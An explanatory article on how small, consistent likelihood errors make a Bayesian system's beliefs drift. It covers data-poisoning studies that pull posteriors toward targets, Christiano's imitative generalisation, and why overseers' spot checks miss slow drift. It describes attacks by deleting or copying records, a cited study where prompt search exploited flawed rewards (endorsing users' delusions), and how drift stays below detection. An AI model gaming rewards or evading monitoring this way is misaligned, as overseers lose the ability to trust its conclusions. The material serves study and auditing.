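# Gradual drift of a Bayesian system's beliefs through small shifts in likelihood

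## How a Bayesian system's belief adds up, and where small shifts enter

In Bayesian inference, a reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the observations. Some spam filters and many statistical models in science work this way, and some proposals for advanced AI would have a system do the same over records far too long for a person to read. Because the method adds up evidence from every observation, it also adds up any small error that favors the same hypothesis each time. After enough observations, the system can be nearly certain of something that a human weighing the same record would call an open question. This drift is hard to notice because no single step looks wrong.

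The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the reasoner takes the observations into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true. For example, if a coin is fair, the likelihood of heads is 0.50.

### Bayes' rule as a running sum

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With two rival hypotheses, A and B, dividing one posterior by the other makes the rescaling drop out, and taking the natural logarithm turns the multiplication into addition:

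log-odds after n observations = prior log-odds + ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, measured in nats. Each ℓ is a log-likelihood ratio, ln[P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)], the amount that one observation adds to the log-odds. Log-odds of zero mean that A has a probability of 50%, and adding 4.6 nats raises it to 99%. The same sum appears in much larger models. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) write the posterior over a whole vector of unknown parameters as the prior times the exponential of the summed log-likelihoods.

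How fast a belief should grow on an honest record depends on how much the two hypotheses' predictions differ. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For probability distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all possible observations x, of P(x) · ln[P(x)/Q(x)], which is the average evidence per observation for P over Q when P is true. If hypothesis A is true and the reasoner has the right likelihoods for both A and B, the KL divergence between A's predictions and B's is the honest evidence rate, the average number of nats that each unaltered observation adds in favour of A. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair, this rate is 0.020 nats per toss, so an observer needs around 230 tosses, on average, to go from 50% to 99% belief in the true hypothesis.

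Now put a human beside the system, with the same record but with the human's own prior and likelihoods. Subtracting one sum from the other gives the belief gap:

belief gap = difference in prior log-odds + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

Here δ is the per-observation shift, the amount by which the system's log-likelihood ratio for an observation differs from the human's. A disagreement about priors adds a fixed amount to the gap between their log-odds, however long the record grows, whereas every observation adds a new shift. Whether the shifts matter depends mostly on whether they have the same sign. Ten thousand independent shifts of 0.02 nats, each up or down at random, typically leave a gap of about 2 nats, while ten thousand in the same direction leave a gap of 200 nats.

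### Reading 0.50 as 0.51

Suppose every observation in a record is neutral. The human gives each one a likelihood of 0.50 under A and 0.50 under B, so the human's belief stays at 50%. The system also uses 0.50 under B but uses 0.51 under A. Each observation then adds ln(0.51/0.50), or about 0.02 nats, in favour of A.

| Neutral observations | Nats added | System's belief in A | Human's belief in A |
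|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 55% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 73% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 88% | 50% |
| 232 | 4.59 | 99% | 50% |
| 500 | 9.90 | 99.995% | 50% |

About 230 readings are enough. The system's confidence rises at almost exactly the same pace as that of the honest observer with the 60% coin, so nobody could tell from the rise alone whether it came from a real discovery or a misreading in the second decimal place.

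The drift in the example happens only if the overrated outcome keeps turning up or the system's estimates don't have to add up to one. When they do have to add up to one, a probability of 0.51 for one outcome leaves only 0.49 for the other. Over a long run of fair coin tosses, a system that expects 51% heads under A gains 0.0198 nats on each head and loses 0.0202 on each tail, so it ends up slightly less convinced of A than when it began. Estimates that don't have to add up to one are common, since nothing makes a model that scores each observation separately keep its scores to a common total.

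The size of the error in nats also depends on the likelihood being misread. Reading 0.05 as 0.06 is the same error of one hundredth, but it adds 0.18 nats, so about 25 such readings shift the belief as much as 230 of the earlier ones.

### Four points of entry

Shifts can enter through the observations, the likelihood estimates, the number of observations, or the assumption that justifies adding the terms.

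Altering the observations is the most obvious way to shift the system's beliefs. If someone edits the record, the system updates correctly on a false entry. Naveiro and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker perturbs the numerical values in a data set to pull a posterior towards a chosen target. Random recording errors tend to cancel, so a steady push in one direction usually requires an adversary with access to the record. A common exception is a badly calibrated instrument, which is off by the same amount in the same direction every time.

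With altered likelihood estimates the record is intact and the system attaches the wrong number to it. The 0.51 belongs here. An adversary can bring this about by corrupting the examples from which a system learns its likelihoods, but none is needed. Any learned estimate is approximate, and in a misspecified model, none of whose hypotheses matches the process that produced the data, the errors can lean one way indefinitely. (Humans misweigh evidence too, so a shift does not by itself show which side is wrong.)

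Deleting and repeating observations leaves every remaining entry genuine. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) represent this tampering by giving each observation a weight, which is 0 if the attacker deletes it, 1 if it is unchanged, and k if the record now holds k copies. The weight multiplies the observation's log-likelihood, so in the terms used above the shift is (weight − 1) · ℓ. Their victim is an "oblivious" Bayesian, who has not allowed for an adversary, and they found that modest tampering altered the victim's beliefs substantially. In the follow-up by Naveiro and colleagues, deleting a handful of observations was enough to reverse a decision based on the posterior. Both results are worst cases, because the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, and picks the few entries that matter most. This produces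 a few large shifts rather than many small ones. Naveiro and colleagues point out that the same calculation, run in reverse, can be used to audit how fragile a decision is.

Accidents produce the same weights, as when a web crawler stores a page twice or a sensor fails in cold weather. Losing entries at random does little harm on average beyond slowing the system's learning. The loss is more harmful when the chance of losing an entry depends on what the entry shows, as when journals don't publish null results.

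The remaining way for small shifts to enter is through dependent observations, which are probably the easiest source to overlook. Adding log-likelihood ratios is valid only if the observations are independent of one another once the hypothesis is fixed. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a technical commentary on the AI design described below, needs this assumption to get from Bayes' rule to a sum. If ten newspapers retell one witness's story, and the story is worth 0.5 nats, a system that counts ten independent reports adds 5 nats and goes from 50% to 99.3%. The shift is smaller when reports overlap less. If a report is worth 0.50 nats alone but only 0.48 to someone who has read the earlier ones, counting it in full creates an error of 0.02 nats, the same as in the running example.

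This can happen without an adversary, although one can exploit it by planting a claim in several places. Checking a few items together doesn't always reveal the overlap. The *Notes* illustrate this with a four-sided die. Of the events "one or two", "one or three" and "one or four", any two happen together a quarter of the time, and so do all three. If the last event is replaced with "two or three", each pair still happens together a quarter of the time, so checking only the pairs would show no difference, but all three can no longer happen together.

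### A design that sums human judgements

Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed an AI design in which the running sum is explicit. He worried that a neural network that fits past data well may generalize to new questions in ways that no human would endorse, because its built-in preferences among hypotheses (in effect its prior) are strange. He wanted a human's prior to guide generalization instead. But the data may include billions of examples, and a person can read only a few pages.

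His answer is a background text, z, which the human takes as given. It might hold a few forecasting rules, some assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities. The human judges how plausible z is on its face. The human also judges, for one example at a time, how probable the recorded answer y to a question x would be if z were true. A model f learns to imitate those likelihood judgements, so that it can supply them for the entire data set, and a search then looks for the text with the highest score:

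score(z) = ln prior(z) + sum over all examples of ln f(y | x, z)

Humans use the winning text to answer a sample of the new questions, and another model learns to imitate their answers and answers the remaining questions.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, calls it imitative generalisation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates it with a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with many white pixels in the lower half" fit those photographs equally well, and a network might learn either. A human who has never heard of huskies still finds the first far more plausible, and the prior term in the score uses that judgement to choose between them. Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask people for these probabilities directly,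 so in her version they compare pairs of texts or pairs of examples, and the models learn a scale from the comparisons.

Sources disagree about what z is. Christiano meant it to express a full range of uncertainty, with a KL divergence from the human's prior replacing the prior term, and Barnes told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, that the aim was the best distribution rather than a point estimate. The *Notes* reply that every concrete write-up of the procedure has amounted to picking the single highest-scoring text. The disagreement hardly matters for drift, because the summed log-likelihoods drive the result either way. The prior term is also vulnerable to small shifts. If z consists of many statements, its log-prior is a sum with one term per statement, and the *Notes* doubt that people who can hold only a few statements in mind at once can estimate it.

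All of this is still a proposal. Barnes said on the podcast that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work as it stood, and in 2026 a commenter on a related post still knew of no empirical work on it. The proposal is useful here because it shows what happens to small errors when a machine adds up millions of imitated human judgements.

### What the search does to small errors

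The next step is an inference from the form of the score, and no experiment on this design supports it. The model f imitates the human imperfectly, so each text's score is the score the human would have given plus the sum of f's errors on that text. A search for the highest total therefore favours both texts that deserve a high score and texts on which the errors happen to be positive.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, with independent errors of about 0.02 nats each, as likely to be up as down. The errors on any one text then add up to roughly 2 nats in either direction. Among a million texts of equal merit, the luckiest would score almost 10 nats too high, an average overestimate of only a thousandth of a nat per example. If some feature of the wording led f to overrate every example by 0.02 nats, the excess would be 200 nats. The human prior can offset some of this, but it counts only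 once, however many examples there are. If the human marks down the snow text by 10 nats, an overestimate of 0.02 nats on each of 500 husky photographs cancels the penalty.

Two pieces of indirect evidence support the inference. A reader asked Christiano whether an image classifier built this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to make a model err. He said it would, for the same reason as existing classifiers. The same worry applies to z, because it is an input to f and the search tunes it. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic search over instructions for a language model in three settings with deliberately flawed reward rules. The search found instructions that exploited the flaws. In one setting, the winning text had the model endorse the delusions of trusting users and debunk those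 of sceptical ones. However, those flaws were planted and large, and the resulting texts usually described the exploit in plain English. A text that gains only a thousandth of a nat per example might contain nothing that a reader would find odd.

As a safeguard, Barnes's procedure has the operators collect fresh human judgements on the current z as the search moves, and retrain the models on them. That should remove errors big enough to show up in the fresh sample. But Christiano conceded, in reply to a question about rare failures, that this sort of training gives only "a bound on average quality". Even an average error of five billionths of a nat adds up to 5 nats over a billion examples, enough to raise a belief from 50% to just over 99%.

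### The human reference belief

The human reference belief, the baseline for measuring the gap, is the belief the human would hold after weighing every observation in the record. It is close to what Barnes wants her system to reproduce, which is the answer a human would give after learning from all the data the model has learned from. In most cases of interest this belief is hypothetical. If a person could work through the whole record, there would be little need for the system, and a person who tried would tire and change standards along the way.

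The belief gap therefore usually has to be estimated from a sample. The overseers draw some observations at random, ask the human to weigh each one, average the differences between the human's figures and the system's, and multiply by the number of observations in the record. This also multiplies the sampling error. For example, if the record has 10,000 observations and the differences in a random sample of 400 have a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats, the average shift has a standard error of about 0.01 nats. Multiplying by 10,000 gives the estimate of the belief gap a standard error of about 100 nats.

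## Estimating how far small shifts can move a given system

A sample too small to measure the belief gap can often still show whether the system is heading towards the right conclusion. That depends on whether the average shift is smaller or larger than the honest evidence rate. In the example above, a sample of 400 estimated the average shift to within about 0.01 nats. That is precise enough if honest observations carry 0.5 nats each, but far too imprecise if they carry 0.005.

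### The reversal threshold

Let r be the honest evidence rate and s the average per-observation shift against the true hypothesis. Each observation adds r − s, on average, to the system's log-odds in favour of the truth. When s is below r, the system still reaches the right conclusion, but it needs r/(r − s) times as many observations as it would without the shift. When s is above r, more data makes the system more confident of the false hypothesis.

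A coin lands heads 55% of the time. Hypothesis A gives that rate correctly, and hypothesis B puts it at 45%. Each head adds 0.20 nats of evidence for A, and each tail subtracts the same amount. Heads come up 10 percentage points more often than tails, so the evidence for A grows by an average of 0.020 nats per toss. A human and a system both start at even odds, and the human counts the evidence correctly. If the system undercounts the evidence for A by 0.03 nats on every toss, then after 1,000 tosses the human's log odds for A will be about +20 nats and the system's about −10. The human will be almost certain of A, while the system will give it a probability of about 0.005%.

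These totals vary by chance by about 6 nats either way, and they vary together because the human and the system see the same tosses. The system would still lean towards A in roughly 6% of such records after 1,000 tosses, and in practically none after 10,000.

A shift of 0.015 nats stays below the threshold. The system then gains about 0.005 nats per toss and needs around 900 tosses to reach 99%, where the human needs 230. At the point where the human typically reaches 99%, the system is at about 76%. The belief gap keeps growing by 15 nats per thousand tosses, although both eventually become certain of the same thing, so a large gap in nats doesn't by itself mean that the two disagree about the answer. (A shift towards the truth is less dangerous, but it brings the system to 99% on evidence that justifies less.)

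Small shifts mislead a system most easily when each observation is only weakly informative. The table compares pairs of coins, and the first rate in each pair is the true one. The last column gives the percentage by which the system would have to overrate the likelihood of every toss under the false hypothesis to cancel the evidence for the true one.

| True rate | Rival rate | Honest evidence rate (nats) | Tosses to go from 50% to 99% | Overrating that cancels it |
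|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.76 | 3 | 480% |
| 75% | 25% | 0.55 | 8 | 73% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.081 | 57 | 8.4% |
| 55% | 45% | 0.020 | 229 | 2.0% |
| 51% | 49% | 0.0008 | 5,743 | 0.08% |

Halving the difference between the two rates cuts the honest evidence to about a quarter, and the tolerable shift falls with it. This is a problem for a system valued mainly for drawing conclusions from a huge number of faint clues, because when the clues are faint, very small errors can reverse the conclusion.

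Most records mix strong and weak evidence, so the outcome depends on how the average error per document compares with the average evidence per document. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 documents each carry 0.5 nats in favour of the truth, and the other 9,900 carry 0.001 nats each. The correct total is about 60 nats. If the system misjudges every document by 0.01 nats in the wrong direction, the total error is 100 nats and the system ends at about −40, favouring the wrong conclusion. The weak documents account for 99% of that error, although they supply only about a sixth of the evidence.

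Tempering, which raises every likelihood to a power below one, shrinks r and s in the same proportion, so it slows this kind of drift without changing its direction.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

So far one hypothesis has matched the coin exactly. Real models are usually misspecified, and the threshold then depends on which hypothesis comes closest. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates on the hypothesis, or hypotheses, with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. For two hypotheses the reason is visible in the average evidence per observation:

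average evidence for A over B = KL(truth, B) − KL(truth, A)

Here KL(truth, A) is the KL divergence between the true process and A's predictions. On average, each observation favors the hypothesis with the smaller divergence, even if it fits badly.

If the coin lands heads 52% of the time, A at 55% is nearer the truth than B at 45%, and it gains 0.008 nats per toss on average. After a long record, any Bayesian with only these two hypotheses will be certain of A, even though A is false. The shift needed to push the system toward B also falls, from 0.020 nats per toss to 0.008. With a fair coin, A and B are equally near the truth and the threshold is zero. The log-odds then wander, typically ending about 20 nats from where they began after 10,000 tosses, and any consistent shift eventually determines which hypothesis the system favors.

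The prior gives no lasting protection against small shifts in likelihood. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves, for a general class of models, that there is a smallest closed set of hypotheses on which the posterior concentrates. That set doesn't depend on the prior, because changing the prior changes the posterior probability of any set of hypotheses by at most a bounded factor.

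A careful human may not want to follow the system to the nearest hypothesis. Economists call the nearest value of a parameter its pseudo-true value. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) considers a Bayesian who knows the distribution of the data perfectly and has a joint prior over that distribution and the parameter. It studies when this person's beliefs about the parameter would concentrate on the pseudo-true value. Since this happens only under certain conditions, the human reference belief may not concentrate on the nearest hypothesis either. A human who suspects that the list of hypotheses is incomplete can reserve some probability for "none of these", and so can end up far less sure of A than the system, even if the two agree on every likelihood under A and B.

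### Likelihoods that have to sum to one

The shift of 0.03 nats in the coin example applied to heads and tails alike. One way to produce it is to lower both of A's likelihoods by 3%, from 0.55 to 0.534 for heads and from 0.45 to 0.437 for tails. They then add up to 0.970, but the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 1.

Any set of scores splits into proper probabilities and a leftover. Dividing a hypothesis's scores by their total gives predictions that add up to one, and the total acts as a bonus or penalty on every observation. Berk's comparison then becomes:

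system's average evidence for A over B = KL(truth, B′) − KL(truth, A′) + ln(A's total) − ln(B's total)

A′ and B′ are the rescaled predictions. In the coin example they are exactly right, and ln 0.970 (−0.03) accounts for the entire shift.

Requiring each total to equal one removes the last two terms. If the system's likelihoods for the true hypothesis, A, are also exactly right, KL(truth, A′) is zero and the remaining term cannot be negative. A then cannot lose ground on average, whatever mistakes the system makes about B. The worst such mistake is to give B the same predictions as A, in which case the system learns nothing.

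A loses to a correctly stated B only if the system badly misstates A's rate of heads, putting it below 45% or above roughly 65%. At a stated rate of 66%, for example, A loses to B by about 0.006 nats per toss on average. If the likelihoods did not have to sum to one, a 2% error in them would be enough.

The difference arises because the errors in a properly normalised hypothesis almost cancel near the true rate, as in the earlier example of 51% heads. For a coin with a true rate p, a small error e in the hypothesis's stated rate lowers its expected log-likelihood by about e²/[2p(1 − p)] nats per toss. For a fair coin, an error of one hundredth lowers it by 0.0002 nats, a hundredth of the reduction from the free error.

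This protection weakens as the rival hypotheses get closer together. If the true rate is 51% and the rival hypothesis is 49%, stating the true hypothesis as 54% is enough to reverse the drift. In a misspecified model, there may be no margin. Suppose the coin is fair, hypothesis A is 55% and its rival is 45%. Stating A as 54% brings it slightly nearer to the truth and adds 0.0018 nats per toss to its log-odds on average, so after about 2,500 tosses the system's log-odds differ from the human's by about 4.6 nats.

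The guarantee also assumes that nothing filters the observations before they reach the system. A source that passes on every tail but leaves out more than about 18% of the heads can move the beliefs of a system with perfect likelihoods towards B.

This protection is usually missing for one-off observations such as reports. A coin toss has two outcomes, but a witness statement or a news article could have been worded in countless other ways. When overseers ask a system how probable a particular report would be if A were true, it never has to give probabilities for the reports that didn't arrive. Its probabilities for all possible reports could therefore add up to 0.97 or 1.03 without anyone knowing. Asking people for comparisons, as in Barnes's version of imitative generalisation, doesn't fix the total either. If they judge only which of two examples a background text makes more probable,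 adding 0.03 nats to every score under that text would change none of their answers.

A language model's next-word probabilities add up to one over its vocabulary, which keeps the total over complete texts from exceeding one. A likelihood that the model writes out as a number isn't constrained this way. Overseers can partly check these likelihoods by sorting possible reports into a few exhaustive categories, such as "supports A", "supports B" and "neutral", and asking for the probability of each category under each hypothesis. The probabilities under each hypothesis should add up to one. This doesn't check the relative probabilities of reports within a category, and whoever chooses the categories may choose them badly.

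### Auditing a fitted model

Most statistical models estimate quantities, such as the effect of a treatment, instead of choosing between two hypotheses. For these, Naveiro and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of giving one observation slightly more or less weight:

change in the posterior mean of h, per unit of weight on observation i = Cov(h, log-likelihood of observation i)

Here h is the quantity of interest, and the covariance is over the posterior. If the parameter values that make an observation more probable also tend to have a high h, giving that observation more weight raises the estimate of h. Bayesian software usually represents a posterior by several thousand sampled sets of parameter values. An auditor can calculate h and every log-likelihood for each sample, take the covariances, and rank the observations by influence without refitting the model.

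In the two-hypothesis case, let h be 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise. The posterior mean of h is then the system's belief p in A, and the covariance is p(1 − p) times the observation's log-likelihood ratio. When p is 50%, deleting a head from the coin record lowers the belief in A by about 5 percentage points.

The formula is reliable only for small changes, and it can be badly wrong when a system is already confident. With log-odds of +20, p(1 − p) is about two billionths, so the formula gives a drop of less than one ten-millionth in the belief in A after a thousand shifts of 0.03 nats. Those shifts actually take the belief from near certainty to 0.005%. For a choice between hypotheses, the auditor should therefore add up shifts in log-odds and convert to a probability at the end.

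The same derivation works for shifts that don't come from changing weights. The auditor writes down the suspected error in each log-likelihood as a function of the parameter, and takes the covariance of that error with h. Suppose the system is estimating the rate of heads, θ, of a fair coin, and overrates the log-likelihood of every toss by 0.2θ nats. This error favours a rate of 55% over 45% by 0.02 nats per toss. After n tosses the posterior variance of θ is about 0.25/n, so each toss moves the estimate by 0.2 × 0.25/n, and all n together move it by 0.05, from 50% to 55%.

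The result does not depend on the number of tosses. For a graded quantity like this one, the displacement is roughly proportional to the shift, and no shift is so small that its error eventually becomes harmless. More data only makes the system more confident in the displaced value. After 10,000 tosses, the posterior standard deviation is about half a percentage point, and the true rate is ten standard deviations from the system's estimate.

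### Studies that pull a posterior towards a target

The most developed experiments on moving a real posterior are the tampering studies introduced earlier, where the method is called posterior attraction. Carreau and colleagues limited the total number of deletions and extra copies, as well as how often any one observation could appear. They measured success by the KL divergence between the attacker's target posterior and the resulting one. Naveiro and colleagues kept the limit on total changes but let the attacker target a single average or a decision and ignore the rest of the posterior. The table gives their results on real data.

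| Data | Quantity | Observations altered | Posterior mean before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican microcredit trial, 16,560 businesses | Effect of microcredit on profit | 20 deleted or copied (0.12%) | −4.71 | 6.28 |
| Boston housing, 404 homes | Effect of the number of rooms on price | 30 deleted or copied (about 7%) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Meuse river survey, 152 soil samples | Effect of frequent flooding on zinc | 20 deleted (13%) | 0.42 | 0.05 |
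| Minnesota radon survey, 919 homes | Expected health cost minus cost of remediation | 7 deleted (0.76%) | 188 | −24 |

The microcredit result has the clearest consequence for policy. Before the attack, the 95% credible interval (the range holding 95% of the posterior probability) slightly crossed zero, which gave no reason to expand the scheme. Afterwards it ran from 0.02 to 12.43, and a policymaker would probably have concluded that microcredit raises profits. The Boston result shows that an attack can be selective, since the estimated effect of a house's age barely changed. That attack mostly removed expensive houses with many rooms and cheap ones with few. It picked similar houses when the researchers gave the model a different prior, so an attacker with plenty of data may not need to know the model's actual prior. In simulations with 100 observations, Carreau and colleagues also found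 that noisier data were easier to manipulate.

*Posterior attraction with exponential-family likelihoods and their conjugate priors* (Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday, 2026) covers attackers who can change the recorded values themselves. According to Naveiro and colleagues, the analysis applies to models in which the prior and posterior have the same mathematical form, such as a normal prior for the mean of normal measurements. This is closer to the case of many small shifts, since every recorded value can change a little. In a simple normal model with a weak prior, adding the same small amount to every measurement moves the posterior mean by that amount, however many measurements there are.

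In the soil study's scenario, a regulator is deciding whether to restrict building on land that often floods. On the original data, the credible interval for the flooding effect ran from 0.18 to 0.66, entirely above zero. After the attack deleted 20 samples, it ran from −0.21 to 0.30. The second interval comes from one of the attack's best runs, but the two strongest methods also brought the estimated effect close to zero on average over five runs. Deleting the 20 samples that most visibly supported a flooding effect shifted the estimate much less, because the model also used distance from the river, elevation and location to explain the zinc.

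In the radon study, the regulator had to decide whether to require remediation in a new home in Lake County. Remediation cost 2,000 units, and the expected health cost without it was about 2,188. Removing seven homes in five other counties from the data lowered that expected cost to about 1,976, which reversed the decision. The model shares information between counties, so the deletions lowered both the radon level it predicted for Lake County and its uncertainty about that level. The researchers had picked Lake County because the margin was narrow, so the result is better evidence about close decisions than about the survey as a whole.

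An auditor who checks only the estimate under suspicion can miss other damage. In a simulated regression with two strongly correlated predictors, an attack moved the estimate of the first coefficient, whose true value was 2, to about zero. It also moved the estimate of the second from about −0.8 to 0.7, although the attacker was not targeting it. Another attack increased a coefficient's posterior variance more than tenfold while its mean stayed close to the original.

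*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) studies attacks that leave the posterior unchanged. The attacker makes limited changes to the description of a new case, so the model makes a bad prediction even though its beliefs are sound. These errors don't accumulate unless the system later treats its own predictions as evidence.

### Deleting a few observations and shifting many

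Statisticians can measure how easily a conclusion changes when a few observations are removed. Broderick, Giordano and Meager, in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), look for the smallest proportion of a sample whose removal would reverse a conclusion. Testing every subset is impractical, so their method gives each observation an influence score and removes those with the highest scores. Nguyen and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to Bayesian models fitted by sampling.

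Scoring the observations only once can make a result look more robust than it is. Naveiro and colleagues tried a one-pass attack that is essentially the same calculation when restricted to deletions aimed at one average. On the soil data, it failed to bring the flooding effect to zero even with 40 deletions, whereas methods that recalculated influence as the posterior moved did so with 20 or 30. An auditor who relied on the single pass would have overestimated the number of deletions needed by a factor of two or more.

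Even a perfect deletion test does not measure exposure to many small shifts. Suppose 10,000 tosses of the 55% coin give 5,500 heads and 4,500 tails, which together favour A by 200 nats. An attacker who could only delete tosses would have to remove 1,000 heads, a tenth of the record, to bring the total to zero. By that test the record looks far more robust than the microcredit trial, but a free shift of just over 0.02 nats per toss against A would also cancel the whole total.

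A record can also fail the deletion test yet withstand a larger uniform shift than one that passes. If ten observations out of a thousand carry 3 nats each and the rest carry nothing, deleting those ten removes all the evidence for the conclusion, but a uniform shift has to reach 0.03 nats per observation to cancel it.

By the covariance formula, the deletion test adds up the few largest influences, while a small change in every weight adds up a small fraction of every influence. With 10,000 normally distributed measurements, deleting the highest 1% lowers the estimated mean by 0.027 of the measurements' standard deviation, or nearly three posterior standard deviations. Raising the weight of every below-average measurement by 3.4% and lowering the weight of the rest by the same percentage has the same effect.

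The published figures allow rough estimates for the two environmental surveys. The original flooding estimate was about 3.4 posterior standard deviations above zero. If the posterior is roughly normal, the whole soil survey provided 5.9 nats of evidence for an effect of 0.42 over no effect, or 0.04 nats per sample. A free shift of 0.04 nats per sample against the effect would offset the survey's evidence for it without deleting any samples. In the radon survey, detectors that read about 9% low in every home would bring the expected health cost below the cost of remediation. Neither figure comes from an experiment, and both ignore complications in the models, but they illustrate the kind of calculation that a deletion count leaves out.

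### The brittleness theorems

A more general result suggests that no amount of care in building a model would be enough. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) proved that a model may make the largest possible prediction error even if it is arbitrarily close to the true process, or matches it exactly on any finite number of features. This can happen even after the model has updated on arbitrarily many observations of limited precision. If the quantity to predict lies between 0 and 1, for instance, the model could predict 1 when the answer is 0.

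The result depends on what "close" means. One of the measures in the theorems is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Under another, the Prokhorov metric, distributions also remain close when their outcomes are shifted slightly. Two models can be nearly identical by either measure even when their likelihoods for a particular observation differ enormously.

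In a simplified example, an instrument reports a number between 0 and 1 to six decimal places. The million possible readings are equally likely, and A and B both assign them equal probabilities. After a reading comes in, someone raises its probability under B to one in 10,000 and scales down the rest slightly so that the total is still one. The new B differs from the original by only 0.0001 in total variation, but the reading now adds 4.6 nats in its favour. If the same person does this for 100 different readings, the distance is still only about 0.01, but the readings together add 460 nats in favour of B. A is unchanged and remains exactly right.

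This is consistent with the guarantee that a correctly stated hypothesis cannot lose on average, because the rewritten B does better only on the readings it was rewritten to fit. On fresh readings it would lose about 0.009 nats each time, and its advantage would be gone after nearly 50,000 of them. The main reply to the brittleness theorems is therefore that their notion of closeness allows changes tailored to the observed data. An accidental error already in the model before the data arrived would have the same effect only if it happened to fall on the right few values.

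The reply is convincing when the shifts are accidental, but much less so when something has adjusted the likelihoods after seeing the record. An attacker with access to the record can do this deliberately. The search for a background text in Christiano's proposal could do it without anyone intending harm, because it scores every candidate on the same data.

A stricter definition of closeness, requiring the log-likelihood ratio for every possible observation to be within s nats of the human's, would rule out the tailored changes. The belief gap after n observations then cannot exceed n × s plus any difference in the priors. The coin example with the free shift of 0.03 nats meets this condition and still ends up favoring the wrong hypothesis, so the bound helps only when s is smaller than the honest evidence rate.

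Husain and Knoblauch (2022), in *Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference*, give a more favourable account of Bayesian updating. They treat the posterior as the solution to a minimisation problem and show that this problem is equivalent to a game against an adversary who perturbs the likelihood, where the prior determines how heavily each perturbation is penalised. On this view, an ordinary Bayesian already has protection against some errors in the likelihood. But in the standard form of the problem the prior is counted only once, so this protection doesn't grow as data accumulate, while the effect of a steady shift does.

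## Why checks on single observations miss the drift

One way to supervise a Bayesian system is to pick some observations, ask a person how strongly each one favours hypothesis A, and compare the answers with the system's. This catches gross errors but is almost useless for detecting a steady shift of 0.02 nats, because people's own answers vary by much more than that.

Suppose a person's estimates of the log-likelihood ratio scatter around their considered view with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. Someone who thinks today that two hypotheses explain a document equally well might think tomorrow that one explains it a third better. In the running example, in which the system reads 0.50 as 0.51, the shift is 0.07 standard deviations. If overseers flag every item on which the system's estimate exceeds the person's by more than 0.9 nats, they will flag 0.13% of items without the shift and 0.17%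 with it. Over the 230 items that take the system from 50% to 99%, they will flag an average of 0.31 items without the shift and 0.39 with it. A stricter rule hardly helps, since one that flags 5% of items without the shift flags 5.7% with it.

### Damage grows faster than visibility

Adding up the differences over many items works better. After n items, an average shift of s nats has produced a belief gap of n × s. The human's random errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only σ√n, where σ is the scatter on one item. The visibility of the shift, z, is the gap divided by that standard deviation:

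z = n·s / (σ√n) = √n · s/σ

The damage therefore grows in proportion to n, but the visibility grows only with the square root of n. The last column of the table gives the chance that a test on the summed differences raises an alarm, if its false-alarm rate is 5%.

| Items compared | Belief gap (nats) | Visibility (standard deviations) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 5.7% |
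| 230 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 2,025 | 40 | 3.0 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 6.7 | Almost 100% |

The test still misses the shift about three times out of four when the system reaches 99% confidence. By the time the shift's visibility reaches three standard deviations, the system assigns hypothesis B a probability below 10⁻¹⁷.

If overseers act once z reaches a chosen level, they need (zσ/s)² comparisons, and the belief gap at that point is:

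gap at detection = z²σ²/s

This formula and the bounds below on altered records are original derivations from textbook statistics, not published results about belief drift.

The gap that builds up before detection is inversely proportional to the shift, so a smaller shift does more damage before anyone finds it. With the alarm set at three standard deviations (z = 3), a shift of 0.2 nats per item is typically detected after about 20 items, when the gap is 4 nats. A shift of 0.002 nats typically takes about 200,000 items, and by then the gap is 405 nats. In each case, the alarm has an even chance of having gone off by that point. In this example, only shifts above about 0.18 nats reach the alarm level before they have moved a belief from 50% to 99%.

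However, a tiny shift needs a long record to do this much harm. Over N observations, the largest gap that can build up while the visibility stays below z is zσ√N. For 10,000 observations and z = 3, that is 90 nats, from a shift of 0.009 nats per observation. The honest evidence grows in proportion to N, so on a long enough record it outweighs any shift that stays hidden. If the honest evidence grows by 0.020 nats per observation, this happens after about 2,000 observations.

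All of this assumes that a person weighs every item. If people weigh only one item in ten, picked at random, the system processes ten times as many observations before the overseers have enough comparisons. The gap at detection for the 0.02 shift then rises from 40 nats to 405. Cumulative tests such as CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of evidence for a change, make better use of the comparisons, but they still depend on people making enough of them.

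### Altered observations with a known clean distribution

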